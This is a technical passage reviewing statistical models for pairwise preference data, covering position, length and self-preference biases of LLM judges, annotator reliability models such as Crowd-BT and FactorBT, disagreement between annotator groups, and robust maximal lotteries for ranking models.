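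The direction of position bias varies between judges. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimated position effects for 15 language models that judged answers to factual questions. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the effects ranged from 2.40 in favour of the second answer (DeepSeek-chat) to 1.74 in favour of the first (DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B). Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost neutral, at 0.05 in favour of the first answer, but *BayesJudge* estimated its effect at 2.35 in favour of the second. Position bias therefore seems to depend on the task or prompt as well as the judge, so reusing an estimate from another project would be risky.

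*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) describes length bias as giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra content brings no real improvement. But word count only roughly predicts which answer a judge will prefer. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with equal content, it picked the more elaborate one every time, yet it penalised answers padded with obvious filler.

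Self-preference is a language model's tendency to favour its own output. A model may rank its own answers highly because they are good, so a fair test compares its rankings with those of other judges. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, holds the answer fixed and compares the ranks that different judges give it. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measures how much more often a judge prefers a related model's answers than human annotators do, and subtracts the same excess for six unrelated judges. On Arena-Hard, a set of chatbot questions, *UDA* (2025) found self-preference ranging from −38% to +90%, where a negative value means that a model rated its own answers lower than other judges did.

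Self-preference may be part of a wider preference for familiar text. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour low-perplexity text, which the judging model can easily predict, and *Play Favorites* (2025) cites a similar finding, called familiarity bias. If so, a judge would also favour other models that write like it, and recording which model wrote each answer would capture only part of the bias.

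### When the data record the feature

Suppose the better of two items scores 0.5 higher on the Bradley-Terry scale, and every annotator has a bias that adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing the item on the left. The log-odds that the better item wins are then 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 when it is on the left and 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 when it is on the right.

| Placement of the better item | Share of votes for the better item |
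|---|---|
| Always on the left | 82% |
| Always on the right | 38% |
| Random | 59.8% |
| No position bias | 62.2% |

The better item gets less than half the votes on average if it appears on the left less than about 28% of the time. Random placement keeps its average share above 50%, however strong the position effect is, but the estimated gap between the items still shrinks. An analyst who pools the votes without regard to position gets an estimate of log(59.8/40.2), or about 0.40, instead of 0.5.

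A stronger effect causes a greater loss. With the effect of 2.40 that Xu and colleagues estimated for DeepSeek-chat, the better item would win only 53.9% of randomly placed votes, and the estimated gap would be 0.16. Identifying the better item by a simple count would take about ten times as many votes.

If the data record the position, the analyst can separate the position effect from the true gap between two items by comparing the two placements. Suppose an item wins 82% of comparisons when it is on the left and 38% when it is on the right. These shares correspond to log-odds of 1.5 and −0.5. Half their sum is the true gap, 0.5, and half their difference is the left-side effect, 1. This calculation doesn't need annotator identities, but it assumes that every annotator has the same position effect.

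Averaging the two orders first and then fitting a Bradley-Terry model is a common shortcut, but it distorts large and small gaps differently. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, show that the averaged shares generally do not fit any single set of Bradley-Terry scores. Take three items with true gaps of 1.5 between A and B and between B and C, again with a left-side effect of 1. The averaged shares give gaps of 1.23 for each of these pairs, which add up to 2.45. But the averaged share for A against C gives a gap of 2.61. Cai and colleagues therefore include the position effect in the model, with a separate value for each judge:

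log-odds that judge k picks i over j = s_ki − s_kj + b_k if i comes first, or − b_k if i comes second.

They also prove exactly when the data can separate the position effect from the scores. Showing one pair in both orders is enough if the comparison graph is connected, but it isn't necessary. If annotators compare A with B, B with C and C with A, each in only one order, adding the log-odds around the triangle cancels the score gaps and leaves a multiple of the position effect. The method fails if, for example, a company only compares old systems with new ones and always puts the old ones first. Any advantage for the old systems could then come from their quality or their position.

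To test the model, Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgements from 21 language models on three sets of human preference data, presenting each pair in both orders. They then took five order-sensitive judges and kept mostly one order, with 5% of the comparisons swapped. A pooled Bradley-Terry model became much worse at predicting held-out human judgements, while the models with position effects stayed stable. Adding eight artificial judges that chose by position alone made the pooled model even worse.

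### Biases that differ between annotators

An average position effect can hide strong individual ones. In the example with a true gap of 0.5, suppose half the annotators have a left-side effect of 2 and the other half have a right-side effect of 2. The better item then wins 55.3% of the votes, whichever side it appears on. An analyst without annotator labels would find no position effect and estimate the gap at 0.21. With labels, the analyst could see that some annotators mostly choose the left and others the right, and adjust for this when estimating the gap.

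Bugakova and colleagues built a model called FactorBT for this purpose. For each comparison, the analyst lists features that should not affect the answer, such as position or a page's background design. A feature is coded 1 if item i has it and j does not, −1 if j has it and i does not, and 0 if both or neither have it. The probability that annotator k chooses i is

P(k chooses i over j) = q_k p + (1 − q_k) b_kij.

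Here p is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability and q_k is the probability that annotator k gives an unbiased judgement. Otherwise the annotator ignores the items' quality and responds only to the listed features. The probability of choosing i in that case is

b_kij = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_k1 x_1 + r_k2 x_2 + …))),

where the x's are the coded features and each r is the annotator's susceptibility to one of them. An annotator with no susceptibilities tosses a fair coin when not judging properly, which makes the formula the same as BBQ's.

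Suppose an annotator has q = 0.8 and a susceptibility of 2 to the left side. Under FactorBT, an item that is better by 1 wins 76% of this annotator's votes when it is on the left and 61% when it is on the right. Even an overwhelmingly better item wins only 82% on the right, because the biased share of the judgements doesn't depend on quality. Cai and colleagues instead add the position effect to the quality gap, so a large enough gap overcomes it. FactorBT therefore suits annotators who sometimes click without reading, while an added effect suits those who use position to settle close decisions.

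The model can also learn from an annotator with a strong habit. When the same annotator compares two equally good items, the probability that they judged the items rather than followed their habit is 69% if they pick the left one and 94% if they pick the right one, because habit would rarely lead them to pick the right. Bugakova and colleagues compare this with an earlier approach that discards all of a biased annotator's judgements, including the unbiased judgements. Crowd-BT does something similar when positions are random, since it gives someone who always picks the left a reliability near 0.5 and so ignores their votes.

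A gradient method fits FactorBT by adjusting the scores, the q's and the susceptibilities together to maximise the likelihood. The same virtual item that Crowd-BT uses keeps the scores finite. All the scores start at zero. An annotator who always gives the same answer starts with a lower q, and each annotator's starting susceptibilities depend on how often they picked the item with each feature. The result can depend on these starting values.

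In a simulation with 100 items and 100 annotators, the estimated scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the true scores. The correlation was 0.81 for the parameter behind q but only about 0.5 for the susceptibilities, so the model was better at identifying biased annotators than at measuring what each bias was. The reported ranking accuracy of 0.51 is close to guessing, whereas a score correlation of 0.92 would normally put well over 80% of pairs in the right order, so one of these figures is probably wrong.

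The main test used the reading-difficulty judgements from the Crowd-BT study. Bugakova and colleagues added simulated annotators who always chose the first passage, until there were as many of them as real ones. Only FactorBT's accuracy stayed stable. FactorBT was also more accurate than Bradley-Terry and Crowd-BT before the simulated annotators were added, which suggests some position bias among the real ones. Its stability is less surprising than it looks, however, because FactorBT models exactly this kind of annotator.

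Two more datasets, each with judgements by 194 workers, came from the researchers' employer, the search company Yandex. In one, workers compared Google's first page of results with Yandex's fifth page, so Google should have won. The pages didn't show the search engine's name, but some workers could guess it from the design. When the researchers added annotators who always picked the left page, FactorBT and plain Bradley-Terry ranked Google ahead throughout, but Crowd-BT did not, and only FactorBT's estimate was stable.

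In the other dataset, Yandex answered the real query and Google answered an altered one, such as "Tom" instead of "Tom and Jerry". This time half of the added annotators always picked the left page and half always picked Yandex. Only FactorBT and Crowd-BT gave correct results, and Crowd-BT looked more stable, a difference the researchers say needs further study. One possible reason is that Yandex was the right answer to every question, so Crowd-BT would rate annotators who always picked it as highly reliable, and their votes would improve its results.

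Crowd-Kit, an open-source Python library for combining crowdsourced judgements, includes a simpler version of FactorBT. Toloka's documentation page for the model, *crowdkit.aggregation.pairwise.noisy_bt.NoisyBradleyTerry*, lists two parameters for each worker, a skill and a bias, where the bias is the probability of choosing the left item. Ustalov, Pavlichenko and colleagues (2021), in *A General-Purpose Crowdsourcing Computational Quality Control Toolkit for Python*, trace the model to the work of Bugakova and colleagues. It appears to be FactorBT with position as the only feature. On this reading, a worker judges by quality with a probability set by their skill, and otherwise picks the left item with a probability equal to their bias. The model needs labels identifying the workers and a column showing which item was on the left.

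Ustalov and colleagues tested the skill-and-bias model on the reading-difficulty data and on 84,543 comparisons of photographs of people whose ages were known. They used NDCG, which is higher when a ranking puts the right items near the top and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. On reading difficulty, the model scored 0.634 and Bradley-Terry 0.543. On the photographs, the model scored slightly lower than Bradley-Terry, at 0.870 against 0.885. The reading-difficulty score depends on only the top ten places, so a few texts could account for much of the gain. The photographs had about 68 comparisons each, which may have left little for the extra parameters to correct.

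### Position, length and affinity in one model

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, combine several biases in one model, borrowing from psychometrics, the statistics of mental tests. A test taker's mark depends on their ability, but also on the difficulty of the questions and the severity of the examiner. The researchers treat the language model under evaluation as the test taker and the judge as the examiner. For pairwise judgements, their model is

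log-odds that judge r picks A over B = s_A − s_B + position + (affinity of r for A − affinity of r for B) + length effect × difference in length.

The position term is an average plus a deviation for each judge. The affinity term represents a judge's bias towards models from its own provider. A second part of the statistical model handles scores on a scale, with terms for prompt difficulty and judge severity. Fitting both parts together gives each judged model one ability estimate that draws on both kinds of data.

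They applied it to MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, using pairwise judgements and single-answer scores from GPT-4.

| Effect | Estimate | 95% interval as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Position (negative favours the second answer) | −0.165 | −0.253 to +0.076 |
| Length | +0.163 | +0.058 to +0.268 |
| Affinity for the judge's own provider | +0.411 | None |
| Spread of position effects between judges | 0.337 | None |

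If two answers were equally good, a judge with an affinity of 0.411 would pick its own provider's answer 60% of the time, and one with a length effect of 0.163 would pick an answer one standard deviation longer 54% of the time. Katoch and colleagues treat position bias as confirmed, although the printed interval for it includes zero. An upper limit of −0.076 would make the interval symmetric around the estimate, so the paper probably omits a minus sign. The spread between judges is twice the average position effect, so some judges probably favour the first answer. The source of this spread is unclear, because the researchers describe the pairwise judgements as GPT-4's.

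The corrected ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.80 with the plain Bradley-Terry ranking, so the two ordered about one pair of models in ten differently. Position bias probably contributed to the difference, because MT-Bench did not balance the order in which models appeared. The model claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, and llama-13b the reverse. The difference shows that the corrections affect the ranking, but the researchers had no independent ranking with which to check whether they improve it. It also seems odd that models affiliated with a provider received the largest upward corrections, because removing a judge's preference for its own provider's models should lower those models' scores.

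The researchers also ran simulations with 30 models, six ways of scheduling the comparisons and 50 trials per setting. In almost every setting, their method recovered the true ranking from fewer judgements than raw win rates or average scores did, and the gains were largest when the schedule was unbalanced. Win rates are a weak baseline for an unbalanced schedule, so a comparison with plain Bradley-Terry would better show how much of the gain comes from correcting bias.

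Katoch and colleagues argue that correcting bias uses less energy than collecting more judgements, since each comparison needs two models to answer and a third to judge, while fitting the statistical model uses almost none. This is a good argument if the statistical model can estimate the bias.

### Biases that every annotator shares

Xu and colleagues show that pairwise judgements cannot measure a shared bias towards a fixed feature of the items. Let x_i be 1 if answer i is long and 0 if it is short, and let c be the judge's liking for length. Leaving position aside, the model is

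log-odds that i beats j = (s_i − s_j) + c (x_i − x_j).

Adding 0.5 to the score of every long answer and subtracting 0.5 from c leaves the probability of every judgement unchanged, because the two changes cancel. The data therefore determine only the sum s_i + c x_i, which Xu and colleagues call apparent quality. The position effect doesn't have this problem, because an answer's position can change between comparisons while its length is fixed.

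Annotator identity lets us estimate how people's biases differ, but not how large each bias is. Suppose Ann picks the longer of two answers 73% of the time and Ben picks it 55% of the time, which correspond to log-odds of 1 and 0.2. Ann's bias towards length exceeds Ben's by 0.8. The answers may be equally good, with both people biased towards length. Or the longer answer may be better by 0.2, with only Ann biased, or better by 1, with only Ben biased, against length. The votes fit all three explanations. Adding annotators wouldn't help, because raising the longer answer's score and lowering everyone's bias towards length by the same amount would still fit the votes equally well.

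This also makes the affinity estimate on MT-Bench doubtful. A model's provider is fixed, as an answer's length is, so if GPT-4 made all the judgements, a bias towards OpenAI's models would look the same as those models being better. The fitting method penalises large values, and this penalty may have determined how much of the difference was attributed to affinity. The length estimate on MT-Bench is more reliable because each model has one score but gives answers of many lengths. However, if a model's longer answers are actually better, the estimated length effect includes some of that difference in quality.

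Collecting more data does not solve the problem. Xu and colleagues collected judgements on 48 sets of answers and checked how well the model fitted at different values of c, re-estimating the scores each time. The fit was the same at every value, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Software will still report a value for c, because Bayesian models include a prior that pulls the estimates towards zero. In practice, the effect of this prior is to attribute most of any link between length and apparent quality to bias. The correction is right if length and true quality are unrelated, but wrong if better answers tend to be longer.

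The researchers tested this assumption on several kinds of data. They built one set of answers from true and false statements, so they knew the true quality, and then added confident but empty phrases to some. LLMBar contains pairs of answers with human verdicts, and in its adversarial parts the worse answer is superficially attractive. SummEval contains machine-written summaries with human scores, and Nectar contains answers ranked by GPT-4.

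| Data | Measure | Without length correction | With length correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed answers, Llama-3.1-8B as judge | Share of the best five found | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| LLMBar, adversarial "Neighbor" pairs | Agreement with human verdicts | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| LLMBar, natural pairs | Agreement with human verdicts | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| SummEval | Share of the best items found | 0.52 | 0.43 |
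| Nectar | Share of the best two found | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The LLMBar correction also covered formatting and was fitted using the human verdicts, so those rows show that a correction is possible but not that it can be fitted from votes alone. On the "Neighbor" pairs, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer 40% of the time, although that answer was better in only 13% of pairs. On the natural pairs these figures were 55% and 56%, so there was nothing to correct. On SummEval, people gave longer summaries higher scores, so the correction removed real differences in quality.

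The Nectar result is weaker evidence that longer answers were better, because GPT-4 supplied the ranking treated as correct and may itself have a length bias. Human annotators can have the same bias. *PRIMEAPE* defines a judge's length bias as the difference between how often the judge and human annotators prefer the longer answer. By this measure, a judge that prefers the longer answer as often as the annotators do has no bias, even if padding influenced the annotators.

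A longer answer is better when the extra words contain something the reader needs, such as a missing step or a warning. To find out whether a judge also rewards words that add nothing, Xu and colleagues had judges compare a short and an elaborate version of the same content. The two versions share one quality score, which cancels in the comparison, so the result directly measures the judge's preference for elaboration. With this design, the data did determine c, and more comparisons made the estimate more precise. But someone still has to decide that the added words are worthless. The estimate also applies only to the kind of elaboration tested, because GPT-4o-mini rewarded confident phrases and penalised filler.

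If an analyst cannot rewrite the items, trusted judgements on a small number of pairs can show whether a correction helps. Xu and colleagues suggest applying the correction only if it agrees with these judgements at least as well as the uncorrected model does. They tested this rule on 60 sets of answers, drawing the trusted pairs 100 times for each set. With ten or more trusted pairs, the rule never applied a correction where length was a real sign of quality, although with only 60 sets the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. The rule also missed many appropriate corrections, applying them only 34% of the time with ten trusted pairs and 59% of the time with forty.

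## Differences of taste between annotators

The models for carelessness and bias assume that the items have one true order, which each annotator reports more or less accurately. If annotators want different things from the items, these models can treat a minority's honest choices as errors. In the worst case, Crowd-BT turns a 70 to 30 split into near-unanimous support for the majority's order. There is good evidence that people disagree about which answers from language models are better, but it is less clear how much of this disagreement comes from stable tastes.

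### When one true order exists

Chen and colleagues designed Crowd-BT to recover what they call a gold-standard ranking, and they describe an annotator with a reliability near 0 as malicious or poorly informed. These assumptions suit their reading-difficulty data, because the documents had official levels and someone who keeps picking the easier text as the more challenging one has probably misunderstood the task. They suit questions of style or values less well, because a person who prefers blunt answers to tactful ones may have read both carefully and reported the preference correctly.

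Researchers also use reliability models for such questions. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) estimate annotators' reliability from judgements of which reply is more helpful. They assume that every comparison has a hidden true preference, by which they mean a statistical summary of conflicting judgements, not the only correct answer. An annotator whose idea of helpfulness differs from this summary still gets a lower reliability estimate.

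*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that uses reward models. It lists three conditions under which disagreement is mostly random error. Annotators must understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views, and be able to express those views through the task without distortion. These conditions don't seem sufficient, because two people can agree on what "funny" means, have stable senses of humour and still laugh at different jokes.

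*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) describes *MENTAT*, a psychiatry dataset in which questions about diagnosis, treatment and monitoring each have one correct answer, but questions about triage and documentation have several plausible ones. Eight experts scored the answers to the ambiguous questions. The researchers converted the scores into pairwise preferences and kept the questions on which experts disagreed most, because removing them might have removed the ambiguity they wanted to capture.

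Lamparth and colleagues use a statistical model that multiplies the gap between two answers by a number for each annotator, as the discrimination model does. But they consider most of the variation between annotators legitimate, since some experts accept a wider range of answers than others. The same parameter can therefore represent skill in one project and strictness in another.

### Seventy people against thirty

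Suppose 100 people each compare items A, B and C in all three pairs. Seventy prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. The other thirty have the opposite preferences, so each pair splits 70 to 30.

Crowd-BT starts by default with η = 1 for every annotator, and first ranks A at the top and C at the bottom. The seventy always agree with that ranking and keep η = 1, while the thirty always disagree and get η = 0. The model then reverses the thirty's judgements, which gives 100 votes for A over B and none for B over A. Only the virtual item keeps the gap between A's and B's scores finite.

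| | A preferred to B | A preferred to C |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share of people | 70% | 70% |
| Bradley-Terry | 64% | 76% |
| Crowd-BT, λ = 0.5 | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

The Bradley-Terry figures are not exact, because no set of scores gives 70% for all three pairs, but they still show a substantial minority. Crowd-BT hides this minority by reversing its judgements, whatever its size, so a split of 51 to 49 would produce the same Crowd-BT scores. The majority's size affects only which of the two orders the model reports.

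With enough judgements from each person, BBQ would give no weight to the thirty's judgements instead of reversing them, because it can't assign anyone a negative quality. The result would again look almost unanimous.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), a paper on learning from several experts' feedback, describes this reversal as a correction for malicious annotators. The correction would be right if the thirty had misread the question as "which is worse?", because all 100 people would then share the seventy's order. But the thirty would give the same judgements if they had the opposite taste, and then the correction would be wrong.

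The example assumes that the two groups disagree on every pair and that nobody makes mistakes, but the problem remains when people do make mistakes. If people in each group pick their preferred item only 90% of the time, A gets 66% of all votes against B. Crowd-BT fits these votes best with a reliability of about 0.9 for the seventy who prefer A and 0.1 for the thirty who prefer B, and scores that make A almost certain to beat B. The result again looks almost unanimous because the model treats everyone's mistakes as unreliability.

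Real groups also agree about some pairs. If the thirty side with the majority on only half the pairs, their estimated reliability is about 0.5, and Crowd-BT classes them as spammers and gives all their judgements no weight. If they dissent on only one pair in ten, their reliability is about 0.9 and the distortion is smaller. Fitted to a single pair on which they dissent, the model estimates that 79% favour the majority's choice, when 70% actually do.

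Crowd-BT can make this mistake only because the data include annotator identities, which show that the same thirty people dissent each time. The model can therefore assign each of them a low reliability. Without identities, an analyst would probably fit the plain Bradley-Terry model, which describes this split much better.

The same labels could also reveal the second group, because any two of the thirty agree on every pair, whereas two spammers would agree only about half the time. An analyst who finds many annotators with low reliability should check whether they agree with one another before discarding or reversing their judgements. Strong agreement would rule out random clicking, but the group might still have misunderstood the question in the same way.

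### Evidence from experts, age groups and languages

MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons of answers from six language models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons. Each pool has only two people, so its majority verdict often depends on how the analyst resolves such splits. Jha avoided this problem by concentrating on the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two pools gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these, and on 9.2% they named opposite winners. In the remaining disagreements, one pool called a tie.

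The 9.2% figure doesn't by itself show that experts and crowd workers have different tastes, because Jha doesn't report how often two pairs of people from the same pool would name opposite winners. Suppose everyone came from one population, and in each comparison 80% of people preferred one answer and 20% the other. Among comparisons where two randomly chosen pairs were each unanimous, the pairs would still name opposite winners 11% of the time.

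Jha also found that the pools disagreed on 48% of comparisons between models of similar overall quality and 51% of comparisons between models far apart in quality. If annotators disagreed only because small differences were hard to see, we would expect less disagreement when the models were far apart. However, the average gap between two models is a poor guide to the gap between two particular answers.

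Despite these disagreements, the experts' and crowd workers' judgements produced the same ranking of the six models. Switching from one pool to the other changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. With about 3,500 comparisons per model, sampling alone would cause shifts of about 1 point, so the pools probably do differ somewhat in their preferences. But most of the disagreement on single comparisons cancels out in the averages.

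The ranking held partly because it had only six models. Two of them were 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places, and at least one model changed place in 28% of Jha's resamples of the data. Jha estimates that the chance of at least one change would be 86% with ten models spread over the same range, and more than 99.9% with twenty. These estimates assume evenly spaced models and use shifts measured for only six. Some of the shift is sampling error, which more judgements would reduce. Even so, a change of annotators is more likely to reorder a leaderboard when its models are closer together.

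In Jha's results, three language-model judges agreed with the crowd workers' majority more often than with the experts' majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. If developers report that a judge agrees with humans 80% of the time, the figure is therefore incomplete unless they also say who the humans were.

Tastes may also differ between demographic groups. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a dataset that Aczel and colleagues also used to test BBQ. Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 language models. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models, and then picked a winner or declared a tie.

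The researchers gave each model an overall score, with adjustments for the participant's age group, ethnic group and politics:

advantage of i over j = (s_i − s_j) + (adjustments for i − adjustments for j) / √3.

Fitting all the adjustments together helps separate the effects of overlapping group memberships. For example, if young Democrats like a model but older Democrats don't, the fit attributes the preference to age. On average, a model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's model Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

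Many of the lower-ranked models had almost equal scores, so a small change in score could move a model several places. This would inflate the differences for all three kinds of group, but it doesn't explain why age stands out. Age might stand out because older and younger people chose different topics. If older people asked more about health and younger people more about computing, the age groups could rank the models differently even if they had the same taste in answers. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which recruited the participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters.

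The same difficulty affects comparisons between languages. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) by the language of the prompt. For each pair of models, they calculated the probability that two randomly drawn language groups had opposite majorities. This probability was 42 to 47% for the five pairs with the most disagreement, usually because English prompts gave a different result from prompts in languages such as Chinese, Polish or Russian. Disagreement was lower for the other pairs. A model may write worse Polish than English, in which case voters in both languages could be rewarding the same qualities.

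The demographic and language data therefore show that rankings depend on who votes, which matters whatever the cause. They are weaker evidence of differences in taste, because the groups judged different conversations. MultiPref provides better evidence of these differences because both pools of annotators saw the same answers.

### Stable tastes and unstable answers

Some disagreement may not reflect preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. An annotator who is required to rate a routine greeting may therefore give an arbitrary number.

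To measure this, the researchers looked for cases where one person had rated two very similar prompts or exchanges on a 100-point scale. They counted the person as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. They used ratings because few datasets of pairwise judgements include the same person judging the same pair twice.

| Dataset | What people rated | Similar pairs | Inconsistent |
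|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Replies from language models | 683 | 19.9% |
| PluriHarms | How harmful a prompt is | 673 | 35.7% |

The PluriHarms figure probably overstates the problem. The 673 cases come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of those pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other. On the other three pairs, which they considered equivalent, ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave the maximum harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

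Of 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM where the prompt, reply and model were identical, 57% were classified as answers with no real preference behind them and 32% as preferences formed on the spot. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These percentages apply only to people who had already given inconsistent ratings, so they don't show that 57% of all answers lack a real preference.

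A repeated question can also distinguish the cases in the 70 to 30 example. If the project showed each pair again later, people with a firm taste would repeat their choices. A spammer would repeat a choice half the time, and someone who picks A with probability 0.8 on each occasion would repeat it 68% of the time. This check needs linked judgements but doesn't use agreement with other people, so it doesn't penalise minority tastes. However, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, it can't detect annotators who consistently apply a different interpretation of the criterion.

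Excluding inconsistent annotators can change whose views count. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable answers bias the results towards permissiveness.

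Part of this link may come from the rating scale. Someone who rates almost every prompt between 90 and 100 can rarely differ by 15 points, while someone who uses the middle of the scale easily can. The filter might therefore remove people with moderate views as well as those with none. The researchers leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces better reward models.

### How to weight dissent

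An analyst can give more weight to annotators who agree with the rest, count everyone equally, or report groups separately. Weighting by agreement works best when the items have a correct order that most annotators can recognise, as with reading difficulty. It reduces the effect of careless judgements without anyone checking each one by hand.

Huang and colleagues argue for it in preference data too. Their method estimates how often each annotator reports the hidden true preference, and uses those estimates to decide which reply won each comparison. It then gives a comparison more weight in training if reliable annotators agreed on it. Using MultiPref's helpfulness judgements, they trained two small language models with three standard methods, with and without this weighting. On Arena-Hard, the weighting raised one model's win rate from 43.7% to 46.6%. Most of the other results also improved,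 but a few fell slightly.

These gains don't show that the dissenting annotators were wrong. Arena-Hard and the other benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, use language models as judges, so the trained models may only have moved closer to those judges' preferences. The method also left 29% of MultiPref's comparisons, many of them contested, out of training because it classed them as ties, whereas simple voting had classed 12% as ties. Leaving these comparisons out may help if annotators were guessing, but if their tastes differed, it removes the comparisons that would show the difference.

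The weights can also hide disagreement between annotators. With the researchers' settings and all annotators counted equally, a comparison split 70 to 30 would get a weight of 0.56, and a unanimous one would get 0.88. If the method assigned the minority a reliability near 0, the split comparison would also get 0.88.

Counting every annotator equally avoids deciding whose taste is right. An item's score reflects how much support it has, which is what a leaderboard of popular preference should measure. However, careless annotators count as much as careful ones, and the result depends on who took part. If a project recruited thirty people from the first group and seventy from the second, the ranking would reverse.

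An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit also gives every judgement equal weight, so someone who judges 200 pairs has ten times the influence of someone who judges 20. An analyst who knows who made each judgement can correct this by dividing its weight by the number of judgements that person made. Petrova and colleagues instead weight age, ethnic and political groups by their share of the census population. This makes the scores more representative in those respects, but averaging can still hide the preferences of a large minority.

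Separate rankings show the disagreement. In the example, one ranking would have A first and the other C, and readers could use whichever suited them. But the analyst needs to know the groups, and each group needs enough judgements for its own ranking. Dividing the data by age, politics and country soon leaves groups so small that their rankings differ by chance. Separate rankings also don't help a company that has to offer everyone the same model.

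Khalaf and colleagues propose replacing the single ranking with a lottery, which gives each model a probability of being chosen. For each pair of models i and j, the margin is the share of votes for i minus the share for j. A lottery is maximal if its expected margin against every model is zero or more, so that no model is expected to beat it. If one model beats all the others, it gets a probability of 1. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, each gets a probability of one third. Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, the lottery doesn't require consistent preferences.

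Maximal lotteries can change sharply with the mix of voters. In one example, English speakers prefer model 1 to the other two and model 2 to model 3, while Spanish speakers prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Each preference is shared by 80% of the group. When English speakers cast 51% of the votes, model 1 beats both others and gets all of the lottery's probability. At 49%, models 1 and 3 each get about half, although model 3 is the English speakers' last choice.

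A robust lottery instead maximises the result for the worst-case mix of groups. The parameter ρ limits how far this mix can depart from the actual one. At ρ = 0 the lottery is the ordinary maximal lottery, and at ρ = 1 it protects every group regardless of size. In the 70 to 30 example, the maximal lottery always picks A, the smaller group's last choice. The robust lottery with ρ = 1 picks A half the time and C half the time. It never picks B, the middle choice of both groups, because within each group B always loses to that group's favourite.

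On LMArena data divided by language, the ordinary lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one spread it across four models. Robust lotteries also improved results for the worst-off groups on held-out votes, on LMArena and among HUMAINE's ethnic groups, with modest losses for the best-off groups. However, a small group can have as much influence as a large one. A robust lottery would also protect a group of spammers or people who misread the question, so the analyst still has to check the quality of the judgements first.

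For questions of taste, repeated questions and gold pairs with an undisputed answer seem to be better checks on annotators than agreement with the majority. A project can then count the remaining annotators equally and publish the size of any split alongside the ranking. If it excludes people for inconsistency, it should also publish the ranking with them included, because the PluriHarms results show that such exclusions can change the verdict.

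## How many judgements each annotator gives

The reliability models, repeated questions and gold pairs discussed so far all need several judgements from each annotator. On a public website the average visitor votes only a few times, so labels that link a visitor's votes may reveal little about that person. When language models act as judges, by contrast, a project knows which model made each judgement and can ask it about thousands of pairs. The project can then easily estimate each judge's reliability precisely, but this precision is of limited use if several judges make the same mistakes.

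### What a short record shows

Suppose an annotator has a Crowd-BT reliability of 0.8 and judges n pairs with gaps so large that the better item is never in doubt. The natural estimate of reliability is the share of pairs the annotator gets right. Its standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / n) = 0.4 / √n.

| Judgements | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.231 |
| 10 | 0.126 |
| 50 | 0.057 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 |

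After three judgements, the estimate of an annotator's reliability is almost useless. An annotator with a reliability of 0.8 has a 10% chance of getting at least two of the three pairs wrong, and Crowd-BT would then treat their judgements as reversed. A spammer has a one in eight chance of getting all three right. Fifty judgements are usually enough to tell the two apart. If we accept annotators who get at least 33 of the 50 right, we accept under 2% of spammers and reject under 1% of annotators with a reliability of 0.8.

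Most real pairs are less clear, so each judgement provides less information about the annotator. Even a perfect annotator under Crowd-BT often picks the lower-scoring item when the gap is small, so disagreeing with the ranking is only weak evidence of carelessness. At a gap of 1, the standard error is 2.6 times as large as on clear pairs, so the annotator has to judge nearly seven times as many pairs for the same precision. These figures apply when the scores are known, but in practice the analyst estimates them from the same judgements, which adds error.

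A prior shared across annotators, like the one in BBQ, prevents the worst mistakes by keeping each annotator's estimated reliability near the average until evidence builds up. Suppose the prior is equivalent to ten judgements on clear pairs, eight of them right. An annotator who then gets one of three pairs right has an estimated reliability of 9/13, or 0.69, instead of 0.33, so the model no longer reverses their judgements.

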